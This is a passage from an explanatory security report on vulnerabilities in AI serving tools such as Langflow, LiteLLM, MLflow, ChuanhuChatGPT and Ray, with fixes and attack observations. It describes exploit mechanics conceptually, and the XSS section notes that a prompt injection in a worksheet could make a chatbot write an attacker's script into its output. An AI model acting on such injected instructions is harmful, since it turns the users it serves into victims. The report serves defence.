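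This suits messages between parts of a single system, where every sender should be trustworthy, but it gives no protection against a sender that an attacker already controls. If TensorRT-LLM runs on eight machines and an attacker breaks into one, that machine has the key, and its pickles can run code on the others. Switching to JSON or msgpack, as Meta and Modular did, also prevents this attack, as long as the receiving program does not use the data to look up functions. The change may take more work, because developers have to decide how to represent every object they used to pickle.

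Digital signatures do a similar job for model files. A signature can show that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it, but not that the publisher is honest. In the Vertex AI attack, the server would have detected the swapped model if it had checked for a valid signature.

### Scanners

A scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them and reports any that call a dangerous function. Hugging Face scans uploaded models this way, with tools that include the open-source PickleScan. Like SGLang's loader, PickleScan relies heavily on a list of known dangerous functions, so it can miss any that aren't on the list.

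A scanner can also read a file differently from the program that later loads it. PyTorch saves models as zip archives, which contain checksums for detecting damage. In CVE-2025-10156, PickleScan stopped with an error if a checksum was wrong, while PyTorch could ignore the checksum and load the model. An attacker could therefore hide a malicious pickle by altering the archive so that a checksum was wrong. The MLflow path flaws had much the same cause, because the code that checked a path read it differently from the code that used it.

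Pickle makes this harder because the loader carries out each instruction as it reads it. A file can contain malicious code at the start and invalid data after it. The loader reports an error when it reaches the invalid data, but by then the code has run. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that were built this way. PickleScan had not flagged either as unsafe.

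A scan that detects malicious code is a good reason to delete the file, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the file is safe. A school that needs a model available only as a pickle can convert it to safetensors in an isolated container with no keys or network access, then copy only the converted weights to the server. Malicious code in the pickle could still run during the conversion, but it would have no keys to steal and no network connection for sending data out.

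## Features that run code: Langflow and LiteLLM

Some features of Langflow and LiteLLM are designed to run users' code, whereas a malicious pickle runs code in a program that its developers only meant to load data. Each box in a Langflow flow runs Python code that a developer can open and edit. A teacher who wants the maths tutor to round its answers could add a few lines of Python to a box, and Langflow would run them on the school's server. LiteLLM lets administrators upload Python functions that inspect messages on their way to a model, for example to remove pupils' names. It can also start other programs that give a model tools, such as a file search.

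These features let developers add their own boxes and checks to the ones that come with the software. But code running on a server can usually read everything the server's account can read, including the keys to paid AI services, so the feature becomes a vulnerability when someone who shouldn't have that access can supply the code.

Langflow lets any logged-in user supply code for it to run. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) calls this "remote code execution as a feature" and notes that Langflow deliberately has no sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what code can reach. Sunkavally, who works for the security company Horizon3.ai, therefore doubted four earlier CVE records for Langflow, which seemed to describe either a server with its login turned off or an attacker who already had an account. Horizon3.ai looked instead for a way to run code without logging in.

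### The code checker that ran the code

Langflow has an endpoint that checks custom code for errors. Before version 1.3.0 it required no login, and it ran part of the code it was checking (CVE-2025-3248). The check had three steps:

1. Read the text and pick out the import statements and function definitions, ignoring everything else.
2. Import each module that the code names.
3. Execute each function definition.

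The third step can run an attacker's code even if nobody calls the function it defines. Python evaluates some expressions in a function definition as soon as it executes the definition. For example, if the definition begins `def mark(answer, tolerance=1/100)`, Python divides 1 by 100 at that point. An attacker can replace the division with a call to another function, including one that runs operating-system commands.

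Sunkavally used decorators, which are expressions attached to the top of a function, and another researcher used default values like the one above. The endpoint also returned error messages to the caller, so an attacker could receive the results in an error. On a server with logins enabled, they could include the main administrator's password.

Langflow's developers fixed the flaw by requiring a login. A logged-in user can still run code through the endpoint, but the editor already allows that. Sunkavally wondered why Langflow distinguishes ordinary users from "superusers", since an ordinary user can run code on the server and take over a superuser's account.

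Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on 22 February 2025. The developers added the fix to the public source code on 5 March but did not release version 1.3.0 until 31 March, so for almost four weeks anyone who read the code changes could have found the flaw. Someone published an exploit on 9 April. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May and gave federal agencies until 26 May to deal with it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

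A second CVE number may cover the same endpoint. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks through CVE-2026-0768 in September 2026. Pentest-Tools.com's *Langflow <=1.2.x* places that flaw in the code-validation function and lists the same range of versions as for the 2025 flaw, so CVE-2026-0768 is probably the same flaw or a close variant.

### The public flow that accepted a visitor's code

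A developer can make a Langflow flow public, so that visitors to a website can use a chatbot without an account. The server stores the flow, and the visitor's browser sends a request to a public endpoint to build and run it. Until version 1.9.0, the request could include a complete flow in a field called `data`. If it did, Langflow built the visitor's flow, including any Python code in its boxes, instead of the stored one (CVE-2026-33017).

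OSV's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) traces that code to Python's `exec` function, which the 2025 flaw also reached. Langflow executed the code while assembling the flow, before the flow started.

The attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which appears in the link that people share. If a server had no public flow, the attacker could create one under Langflow's default settings, which automatically log in any visitor as a superuser. But a superuser is allowed to run code anyway, so the attacker hardly needs the flaw there. The flaw matters most on servers whose operators had turned on logins and then published a chatbot.

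Requiring a login, as the 2025 fix did, would have stopped visitors from using public flows. Aviral Srivastava, who reported the flaw on 26 February 2026, told The Hacker News (*Critical Langflow Flaw*) that the real fix was to remove the `data` field from the public endpoint. The advisory recommends the same change. With the field removed, visitors can still send messages to the stored flow but cannot redefine it.

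For several weeks, operators had trouble finding out which version of Langflow fixed the flaw. Langflow's notes for version 1.8.2 listed the fix, and both the NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix in the code of 1.8.2, and a public exploit worked on both of the official copies they tested. The maintainers confirmed that the fixed version would be 1.9.0, which they had not yet released. The Hacker News had named an early development build, 1.9.0.dev8, as fixed, but the NVD now lists that build as vulnerable too.

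CISA added the flaw to its catalog on 25 March and gave agencies until 8 April to address it. Langflow 1.9.0 came out on 14 April, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), so agencies could not meet the deadline by installing an ordinary release. They had to block the endpoint, use a development build or stop using Langflow.

### Attacks on Langflow servers

The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Sysdig, a company that sells security monitoring for cloud systems, set up decoy Langflow servers within hours and recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw at 16:04 the next day. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks from six network addresses over 48 hours. Four addresses sent identical code that only tested whether the server would run a command. The other two listed folders, read configuration files and copied the server's environment variables,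 settings that often include API keys and database passwords. Sysdig suspects that one attacker controlled the four addresses and another controlled the remaining two.

OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, contains a complete working demonstration of the attack. The attackers could have adapted it, although Sysdig reports that no public exploit existed at the time and that they built their own from the advisory's description. The 20 hours are therefore better evidence of how closely the attackers follow new advisories than of their skill.

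The stolen credentials came from decoys, so they show what the attackers wanted but not how many real organisations lost keys. Before the attack, the scanning requests also created a new flow on each decoy, a step that normally requires a login. The decoys therefore probably had automatic login turned on, and if so, those attackers could have run code without using the flaw.

Other attackers wanted the servers themselves. In July 2026, *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) described attempts to add Langflow servers to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that one attacker controls. Cashdollar works for Akamai, which delivers websites and defends them against attacks. The attackers used the 2025 flaw, more than 15 months after version 1.3.0 had fixed it.

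Their request contained a command for the server to download and start a version of Gafgyt, a long-established malware family. The program ran in the background, received commands over an encrypted connection, and could flood a target with four kinds of traffic. It had no cryptocurrency miner and could not spread to other machines or survive a restart. Cashdollar suggests that AI servers attract such attackers because the servers have fast network connections and often sit outside a company's usual security controls.

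Cashdollar doesn't say how many servers were infected. The request printed in the article may not have worked, because it puts the download command in an ordinary statement, which the checker Sunkavally described would have ignored. The article may have simplified the request, however. Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes an earlier campaign in which attackers successfully used the same flaw to run scripts on Langflow servers and install a different botnet program.

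### LiteLLM's connection test

LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing this. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. The gateway contacts some MCP servers over the network. It starts others on its own machine and exchanges messages with them through their standard input and output, a method known as stdio. The configuration for a stdio server therefore includes a command for the gateway to run.

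LiteLLM lets people test a connection to an MCP server before saving it. From version 1.74.2 until 1.83.7, its two test endpoints took a whole configuration from the request and ran any command it contained (CVE-2026-42271). A command that did not start an MCP server would still run before the test failed.

According to LiteLLM's advisory, saving a configuration required the administrator role, but testing one required only a valid key. In the school example, a teacher with an ordinary key could have run commands on the gateway and read the school's OpenAI key. LiteLLM's settings flaw was also caused by a missing role check. Version 1.83.7 requires the administrator role for both test endpoints, `/mcp-rest/test/connection` and `/mcp-rest/test/tools/list`. Operators who can't upgrade can block requests to these endpoints before they reach LiteLLM.

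MITRE's copy of the record includes a score of 8.8 from Red Hat, which sells products that contain LiteLLM, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives 9.9. Both use CVSS 3.1, and their vectors differ only in scope, which GitLab marked as "changed", meaning that the damage can extend beyond the vulnerable software. GitLab's choice seems better for a gateway, because the keys a gateway stores give access to accounts on other systems.

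### Getting past the key check

Exploiting the LiteLLM flaw seemed to require a key until researchers combined it with a flaw in Starlette, a Python library that LiteLLM and many other AI tools use to handle web requests. SecWest's *BadHost* explains that a request with a single unexpected character could bypass access checks in programs built on Starlette (CVE-2026-48710).

A web request contains a path, which identifies the endpoint, and a Host header, which names the site. Starlette chose the endpoint from the path alone, but LiteLLM's access check took the path from a full address that Starlette had rebuilt from the Host header and the path. A malformed Host header could change where the path seemed to begin in that address, so the check could approve the request as one for an unprotected page while Starlette sent it to a protected endpoint. MLflow's path flaws had much the same cause.

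Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* reports that its researchers combined the two flaws on 1 June 2026 and ran commands on LiteLLM without a key. Horizon3.ai scored the combination 10.0. The attack worked on affected versions of LiteLLM that used Starlette 1.0.0 or earlier, but only if the malformed header reached LiteLLM. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026), which covers LiteLLM's part in the problem, states that most deployments were safe because a service in front of LiteLLM, such as Cloudflare, checks or corrects the header. A LiteLLM gateway connected directly to the internet would have lacked that protection.

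CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalog on 8 June and set a deadline of 22 June, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*. The listing confirms attacks on the connection test but does not show that the attackers used Horizon3.ai's combination, although it came only a week later. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reported that there were no details of the attacks and no confirmation that they involved the Starlette flaw.

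Attackers also had easier ways to get a key. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 public LiteLLM servers. Of these, 9.6% (nearly 300) accepted a default administrator key or required none.

LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixes the connection test but not the faulty reading of the path, which could expose other management endpoints. Version 1.84.0 fixes the path-reading flaw, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-49468*. According to Tenable, Starlette 1.0.1 rejects the malformed part of the header and uses the server's own address instead.

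### Newer flaws in both tools

CrowdSec reports that CISA's catalog included six Langflow flaws by late August 2026. It did not yet include CVE-2026-33497, though CrowdSec had seen requests matching that flaw from 275 addresses in less than two weeks. The flaw, a path traversal in the endpoint for profile pictures, let anyone read files on the server without logging in, including the one that holds the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker with that key could presumably forge a login, and any logged-in user can run code. The NVD's score of 7.5 reflects only the loss of confidential data and leaves out the most serious consequence, code execution. Version 1.7.1 fixed the flaw, but operators also need to replace the signing key.

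In October, Pentest-Tools.com listed another flaw that lets outsiders run code, CVE-2026-93674, in *Langflow OSS <=1.12.2*. It affects versions up to 1.12.2, so version 1.9.0, the safe choice in April, is no longer safe. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical code-execution flaw later that month. The security company Rapid7 then added six Langflow attacks to Metasploit, a free toolkit that both security testers and criminals use. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reports that five of them exploit critical code-execution flaws, including CVE-2026-10134, which has a score of 10.0.

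LiteLLM has had its own series of flaws. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited* that CISA listed CVE-2026-42208 in May 2026, a month before the connection-test flaw. It was an SQL injection, in which text from a request becomes part of a database command. The flaw was in the API key check, so an attacker did not need a valid key. runZero warns in *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* that attackers could combine several of that spring's flaws to run code. In September, Shriki described CVE-2026-59822, in which LiteLLM's MCP endpoint accepted any made-up token as a valid login. Wiz confirmed that hundreds of public servers were vulnerable.

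On 21 October, an attacker published a malicious release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0. It was available on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, for under two hours. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on the affected machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026). LiteLLM's developers at first suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched flaw in their own gateway. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) instead traces the attack to an administrator key that someone had put in a public code repository in May. Patching the gateway would not have stopped an attacker who had that key.

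### Choosing a repair

Removing the caller's code altogether is the strongest repair, because it leaves nothing for an attacker to bypass. This suits a public chatbot, whose visitors only need to send messages, but it would not suit Langflow's editor, where the feature is meant for writing code.

If some users must supply code, developers can limit that ability to certain roles. A role check is quick to add, as LiteLLM's connection test shows, and authorized users can still use the whole feature. But it fails if an attacker steals a key, guesses a default one or gets around the check, as the Starlette flaw allowed. It also gives the software's administrators, in effect, administrator access to the machine. Obsidian Security advises organisations to treat LiteLLM's administrator role that way and give it to few people.

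LiteLLM also lets administrators start an MCP server only with programs on an approved list. Obsidian Security got past this restriction in version 1.88.0 by using an approved tool for running JavaScript packages, which can start any other program. An approved list gives little protection if it includes such a tool, but Obsidian Security calls this a trade-off rather than a bug.

A sandbox should limit the damage even when the wrong person supplies the code, but it is much harder to build. One example is LiteLLM's custom code guardrails, which are functions that inspect messages. The endpoint for testing a guardrail rejected code that contained forbidden words such as `import`. The security company X41 D-Sec found that an attacker could assemble a forbidden word from fragments while the code was running, so the word never appeared in the submitted text (CVE-2026-40217). Obsidian Security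 found that the endpoints for saving a guardrail did not check for forbidden words at all.

LiteLLM's developers first restricted these endpoints to administrators and removed Python's built-in functions from the environment. On 15 April 2026 they replaced the word search with RestrictedPython, a library that allows only a limited form of Python and controls what the code can access. They released the new sandbox a week later in version 1.83.10.

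Attackers were already testing the old version of LiteLLM's guardrail tester. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to its decoys between 15 April and 24 May. Of these, 520 were identical harmless tests on the first day, and attempts to escape the sandbox followed in May. Zenity Labs replayed two of the escapes on a vulnerable copy of LiteLLM. One returned a secret the researchers had planted, and the other ran a command. The attackers also had to guess an administrator key, and they tried 47.

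The new sandbox did not end the problems with guardrails. In September, Shriki reported another way for a logged-in attacker to run code through them and again take full control of the machine (CVE-2026-59821). LiteLLM's standard container runs as root, the account with unlimited rights inside it, so an attacker who escapes the sandbox gets those rights. LiteLLM also offers a container that uses a restricted account. A safer design would run users' code in a separate container that holds no keys, although a Langflow box that calls a paid model needs a key.

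Network isolation can protect a server from flaws that nobody has reported yet, although it does not repair them. If a school had made Langflow's editor reachable only from its own network, an outsider could not have used the 2025 flaw. This would not have stopped the March 2026 attack on a public chatbot, because visitors needed access to the vulnerable endpoint.

Rules that let a server connect only to its model provider would have prevented the attackers that Sysdig observed from sending the stolen keys to their own machine, and would have prevented a server from downloading Gafgyt. They would not have stopped attackers from using the 2025 flaw to read stolen passwords in an error message, because such rules do not block the server's replies.

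## Malicious scripts in the browser and denial of service

A server's replies can also harm the people who receive them. Most AI application frameworks have a web interface, and a browser runs the scripts in any page it opens. In cross-site scripting (XSS), text that one person supplies runs as a script in another person's browser.

Web pages mix text with tags, which are instructions in angle brackets. `<b>` starts bold type and `<script>` starts a program. If a pupil signs up to the maths tutor as `<b>Ana</b>` and the software copies that name unchanged into a class list, the teacher who opens the list sees Ana in bold. The bold type is harmless, but the browser has read the name as part of the page's code, and it could have run a script entered in the same place.

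Such a script can use the reader's login, because the browser attaches proof of that login to requests the page sends to its own site. In a teacher's browser, the script could read the teacher's conversations. In an administrator's browser, it could create accounts or change the server's settings.

The standard fix is output encoding. When the program inserts text into a page, it replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<` but does not treat as the start of a tag. The class list then shows the name as the pupil typed it.

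### When the model writes the script

According to NVD's *CVE-2024-3402* (2024), ChuanhuChatGPT version 20240121 checked what users typed but not the model's output, so a script in that output would run in the browser.

A prompt injection in a worksheet, for example, could put an attacker's script into the chatbot's summary of it, even though the developers may have thought of the model as part of their own program. The flaw was also a "stored" one, meaning that the server saved the text, so the script could run each time someone opened the conversation.

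Encoding every `<` in a model's answer would spoil the display. Models usually write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and tables, and the interface converts this into tags. A better method is to convert the answer first and then remove every tag and attribute not on a short list of harmless ones. If the program cleans the text before converting it, the conversion may create unchecked tags. MLflow's developers made a similar mistake when they checked paths before decoding them.

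Protect AI's *XSS Vulnerability via Insecure Model Output Handling* (2024) also recommends a content security policy, a list of the scripts a page may run, which the server sends to the browser. With a strict policy, the browser blocks an injected script even if the cleaning missed it. Protect AI listed the flaw as unpatched in April 2024 and later gave 20240919 as the fixed version.

Protect AI scored the flaw 6.8, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3402* (2024) shows 5.4. A later ChuanhuChatGPT flaw, in which an uploaded HTML file ran as a page on the site, also scored 5.4. OSV's *CVE-2024-8400* (2025) gives a vector in which the attacker needs an account, the victim has to open the file, and the harm to confidentiality and integrity is Low. The Low rating seems fair if the victim is a pupil with a few saved chats, but it understates the harm if the victim is an administrator.

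### An image file that contains a script

LoLLMs, another web interface for language models, let users add images to a discussion, including SVG files. An SVG file describes shapes in text and can contain scripts. LoLLMs had a function that removed script tags and the attributes that run code in response to events such as a click, but it missed other ways to include a script in an SVG file, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-6581* (2024).

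The script in the uploaded SVG image ran when an authorized user opened the image's web address directly. Browsers do not run scripts in an SVG that a page displays as an ordinary picture, so the attacker would have had to persuade someone to follow a link. Protect AI's *Remote Code Execution via Stored XSS in SVG Image Upload* (2024) explains that the script could then send requests that made the server execute commands. An XSS flaw can therefore lead to remote code execution if the victim's account is allowed to run code on the server.

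Protect AI scored the flaw 6.5, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6581* (2024) gives it 9.0. The higher score suits an installation where the victim can run commands. NVD lists version 9.9 as affected, but Protect AI lists it as the version that fixed the flaw, so operators should install a later version.

Protect AI recommends a more complete filter, but developers would again have to think of every dangerous feature. Converting uploaded SVG files to an ordinary image format such as PNG is safer, because PNG files can't contain scripts. A server can also deliver uploads from a separate domain, where a script would not have the user's login.

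Some flaws of this type pose little risk. In LibreChat, an open-source chat interface, a user could insert tags into a page through the header that lists their browser's preferred language (CVELogic, a vulnerability-tracking site, lists this as CVE-2025-8848, with a score of 5.4). Users who edit their own header normally change only the page they receive. To harm anyone else, an attacker would have to control the victim's header or get a shared cache to store the altered page.

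### DNS rebinding: how a website reaches a local server

By default, MLflow accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, at `localhost:5000`. But the user's browser is on the same machine and runs scripts from every website the user visits.

Browsers limit what those scripts can do through the same-origin policy. A script may normally read replies only from the origin its page came from, and an origin consists of a protocol, a host name and a port. The numerical IP address is not part of it. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into IP addresses. In DNS rebinding, an attacker gets around the policy by changing the address of a name they own:

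1. A data scientist who has MLflow running visits `games.example:5000`, a page on the attacker's server.
2. The attacker changes the DNS entry so that `games.example` points to 127.0.0.1, the address that a computer uses for itself.
3. A script in the page sends a new request to `games.example:5000`. The browser looks up the name again and connects to MLflow.
4. The protocol, name and port are the same as before, so the browser lets the script read MLflow's reply.

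The MLflow flaw is CVE-2025-14279. MITRE's *DNS Rebinding Vulnerability in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) lists all versions before 3.5.0 as affected and says a malicious website could read, change and delete experiments. The flaw's severity score is 8.1, with the attack vector set to Network even though the server listens only locally. That setting is reasonable because the attacker can be anywhere and the victim's browser makes the local connection. CISA had no evidence of exploitation when the record came out in January 2026.

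Ollama had the same flaw in 2024. NCC Group's *Ollama DNS Rebinding Attack* describes how an attacker could combine several of Ollama's functions to read files on the user's machine and send them elsewhere. NCC Group's examples of visitors to the malicious site include a headless browser controlled by a web-scraping program, so a server that fetches web pages automatically could be at risk too.

A server can detect the attack from the Host header, which in step 3 contains `games.example`, a name that would not appear in a legitimate request to a local MLflow server. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* explains that version 3.5.0 checks the header against a list of allowed hosts, which by default covers localhost and private network addresses.

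huntr's description in the CVE record instead blames a missing check on the Origin header, which names the site whose page sent the request. MLflow now checks that as well, and it helps against requests from other sites. But browsers leave the Origin header out of a page's ordinary read requests to its own origin, and after rebinding the browser considers MLflow to be that origin. The Host check is therefore the one that stops a rebinding page from reading data.

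Upgrading does not protect every installation. The checks work only with MLflow's default server program, so operators who start MLflow with options for Gunicorn or Waitress instead do not get them. Operators who open MLflow to other machines also have to list the hostnames people will use to reach it. Allowing every host with `*` is a quick way to get rid of connection errors, but it removes the protection, and the MLflow project advises against it.

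A login adds a second barrier. Browsers store logins by site name, so a page at `games.example` would not have the user's login for `localhost`. A local server with no login depends entirely on the Host check.

### A search pattern that takes hours

Other flaws allow denial of service, in which an attacker stops a service without reading or changing anything. One kind of attack uses regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. For example, `a+` matches one or more a's in a row. Some patterns take an extremely long time on certain texts, and exploiting this is called ReDoS, short for regular-expression denial of service.

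ChuanhuChatGPT lets users search their saved chats by keyword. The program treated the keyword as a regular expression and matched it against the chats' file names, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-6038*. A plain word such as "algebra" is a valid regular expression, so ordinary searches worked, but a user could also enter a pattern that takes a long time to match.

*Regular expression Denial of Service*, from the web security foundation OWASP, gives the pattern `^(a+)+$` as an example. It matches text made up entirely of one or more groups, each containing one or more a's. The text `aaaX` does not match because of the X, but many search programs try all four ways of dividing the a's into groups (aaa, aa-a, a-aa and a-a-a) before rejecting it.

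A string of n letters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap either starts a new group or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements. The program also tries arrangements that stop before the last a. This brings the total to about 2ⁿ, so each extra letter doubles the work. The times below assume 100 million attempts a second.

| Number of a's before the X | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | Less than a microsecond |
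| 16 | 65,536 | Less than a millisecond |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 11 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 3 hours |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 130 days |

Limiting the length of the text doesn't help much here, because 40 characters is an ordinary length for a file name. A limit works better against milder patterns such as `a*a*`, for which the work grows with the square of the length (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024, *SoK*). At the same speed, such a pattern would take about a second to process a text of 10,000 letters.

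In most ReDoS flaws, a developer wrote the slow pattern and the attacker can supply only the text. ChuanhuChatGPT let the attacker write the pattern, which is worse because they could adapt it to the file names already on the server. But the flaw is simpler to fix, because a search box for chat titles does not need regular expressions and the program can treat the keyword as plain text.

Where users do need patterns, developers can choose a pattern-matching engine that avoids the problem. Such an engine reads each character once and keeps track of every position in the pattern that the text so far could have reached, rather than trying one arrangement after another. The time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. Go and Rust work this way by default, and Google's RE2 library makes the method available in other languages. These engines do not support some features, such as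 requiring a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part.

ChuanhuChatGPT and many other AI tools are written in Python, whose standard engine has neither this defence nor a time limit, according to Bhuiyan and colleagues. Developers who can't change engines can run the search in a separate process and stop it after a second.

### Do attackers use slow patterns?

Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public account of an attacker using ReDoS to take down a service. Slow regular expressions accidentally caused outages at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019. Many studies assume that an attacker can send 100,000 characters or more, but common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000 characters. Some maintainers dispute ReDoS records for reasons like these.

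Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that attackers may exploit ReDoS more than any other type of flaw. They had earlier compiled a list of 5,000 exploited vulnerabilities from CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and three companies' data, and it included 277 of the 286 ReDoS flaws published from 2019 to 2023. However, none of the 490 ReDoS records they collected was in CISA's catalog.

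That is hard to believe, because it would mean that attackers had used 97% of these flaws without CISA listing any of them. The figure would make more sense if the companies' data included weaker evidence, such as scans or detection rules, which it may have. Even so, the attacks are technically possible. *PUFFERDOS* (2026), which presents a tool for generating attack texts, reports reproducing 96.8% of 31 ReDoS vulnerabilities.

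### The end of an upload

When someone uploads a file through a web page, the browser sends the form's contents in parts, marked off by lines of text called boundaries. In ChuanhuChatGPT version 20240628, an attacker could add a huge number of characters after a boundary, and the server would process them one by one while other users waited, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-7807* (2024).

The cause was very probably in python-multipart, a library that many Python web applications use to read uploads. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1851* (2026) explains that the library skipped bytes after the last boundary one at a time and created a log entry for each. If each entry takes 5 microseconds, 10 megabytes of extra data would occupy the server for 50 seconds. Many of these servers handle all requests in turn on a single thread, so one slow upload delays every user.

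mnqazi, the researcher whom Protect AI's *Denial of Service via Multipart Boundary Manipulation* (2024) credits with the ChuanhuChatGPT flaw, also reported the problem to the library's maintainer. By then, researchers were reporting it separately in one application after another. OpenCVE's *Denial of Service (DoS) in berriai/litellm* (2025) describes it in LiteLLM, where the attacker needed no login, and GitLab's *CVE-2024-7999* (2025) describes it in Open WebUI, another chat interface. Several CVE records may therefore describe a single mistake in shared code.

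Developers who tried to fix the flaw in their own applications left ways for attackers to get around the fix. LoLLMs WebUI rejected extra hyphens after the boundary, but an attacker could use a letter or a digit instead, according to OpenCVE's *Insufficient Patch Leading to DoS in parisneo/lollms-webui*. ChuanhuChatGPT's patch failed when the attacker split the extra characters into lines of ten, as OSV's *CVE-2024-10650* (2025) reports. That attack worked on version 20240918, which Protect AI told users to install in its October 2024 list.

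Version 0.0.18 of python-multipart fixed the flaw for every application that installed it. The library still had no limit on the headers that describe each part of an upload, so an attacker could keep a server busy with thousands of headers or a single enormous one. Version 0.0.27 limits their number and size, according to OSV's *GHSA-pp6c-gr5w-3c5g* (2026). Operators who can't upgrade can limit the size of whole requests, but this only reduces the delay an attack causes, and a server that accepts documents has to allow fairly large requests.

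### Shared servers, restarts and limits

On a laptop with one user, most of these denial-of-service flaws are a nuisance. Someone who types a slow pattern into their own copy of ChuanhuChatGPT can close the program and start it again. On a school's gateway, the same kind of flaw could stop every application that depends on it, perhaps during an exam. The ChuanhuChatGPT and LiteLLM flaws have a severity score of 7.5 in either case.

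Restarting usually ends the outage until the attacker sends another request, but one LibreChat flaw, with a severity score of only 5.7, could keep the service down even after a restart. A user could quickly make many copies of a conversation containing a very large diagram, and the server could then run out of memory when it restarted, according to CVELogic's entry for CVE-2025-7105. An administrator might have to find and delete the copies before the service would work again.

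A program has to apply its limits before it starts resource-intensive work. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to documents, let developers set a maximum number of files to read from a folder, but until version 0.12.41 it loaded every file into memory before applying the maximum. Hugging Face's text-generation-inference, a model server, downloaded any image linked in a prompt and kept the whole file in memory, whatever its size. A safe version would count the bytes as they arrive and stop downloading at the limit, since the server hosting the image may report a false size in advance.

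Operators can also run several copies of a server process, so that one stuck request blocks only one of them. An attacker can block the other copies by sending more requests, so this works best with a time limit that stops stuck processes and a cap on each user's simultaneous requests.

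## Why these servers are a weak point in AI deployments

Attackers probably take a particular interest in AI servers because the servers hold valuable things, their default settings let strangers in, organisations put experimental tools into production, and other products contain these tools without the product owners knowing. The evidence is strong for the first two reasons and thinner for the other two. Missing permission checks, unsafe file paths and slow search patterns also occur in ordinary web software, so they do not explain this interest.

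### What attackers find on a server

The best evidence about what these servers hold comes from break-ins. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described attacks on hundreds of clusters running Ray. Ray is an open-source program that divides AI work, such as training a model, among a group of machines called a cluster.

On the hacked machines, Oligo Security found keys to OpenAI accounts, passwords for production databases, Slack tokens that gave access to an organisation's messages, and Stripe tokens that attackers could use to drain payment accounts. It also found Hugging Face tokens, which an attacker could use to replace a model the organisation had published and so reach everyone who downloaded it. Many of the clusters ran as root.

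AI servers hold keys to the many services they connect to, and those keys can spread further than intended. In March 2026, LiteLLM's developers dealt with a bug that could copy request headers, including API keys, into the gateway's spending logs and the records it sends to monitoring tools (LiteLLM, 2026). The bug affected custom guardrails that returned the whole request. In the school example, anyone allowed to read those logs could have taken a key.

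The machines themselves are valuable too. Most of the attackers on Ray used them to mine cryptocurrency, which needs a lot of computing power. Oligo Security put the rental price of a top graphics machine on Amazon's cloud at up to $858,480 a year, and estimated that the machines the attackers might have taken over were worth almost a billion dollars. That estimate is probably too high, since it would take about 1,165 machines rented at that price for a full year to reach a billion. The attackers will have earned far less, since mining seldom covers the cost of renting such machines, but they could still profit because someone else was paying the rent.

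Like ordinary company databases, AI servers hold secrets, but they are unusual in combining keys to many other services with expensive hardware that a thief can use immediately.

### Defaults in LocalAI, Ollama and Ray

By default, LocalAI runs without an API key. Its security guide tells operators never to expose the server without keys and to give each client a different one. Separate keys make it easier to revoke a stolen one, but each still carries full administrator rights. A school's tutor bot, for example, only needs to query models, but its key would also let it delete them.

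Ollama has no login either, but by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that changing one setting opens it to the internet. Ollama's default is safer than LocalAI's lack of a key, because strangers can't reach the server until its operator changes that setting. But anyone who wants to use Ollama from a second computer has a good reason to change it, and visitors then need no password.

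Ray had the most dangerous combination of weaknesses. Its dashboard required no login, so anyone who could connect to it could submit a job containing any command. Oligo Security found that many published templates for installing Ray in the cloud made the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network interfaces.

### The dispute over Ray's missing login

The security consultancy Bishop Fox reported flaws in Ray to its developer, Anyscale, in August 2023. Protect AI had already reported two of them, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. Five CVE records followed in November. Anyscale fixed four of the flaws but not CVE-2023-48022, Ray's lack of a login.

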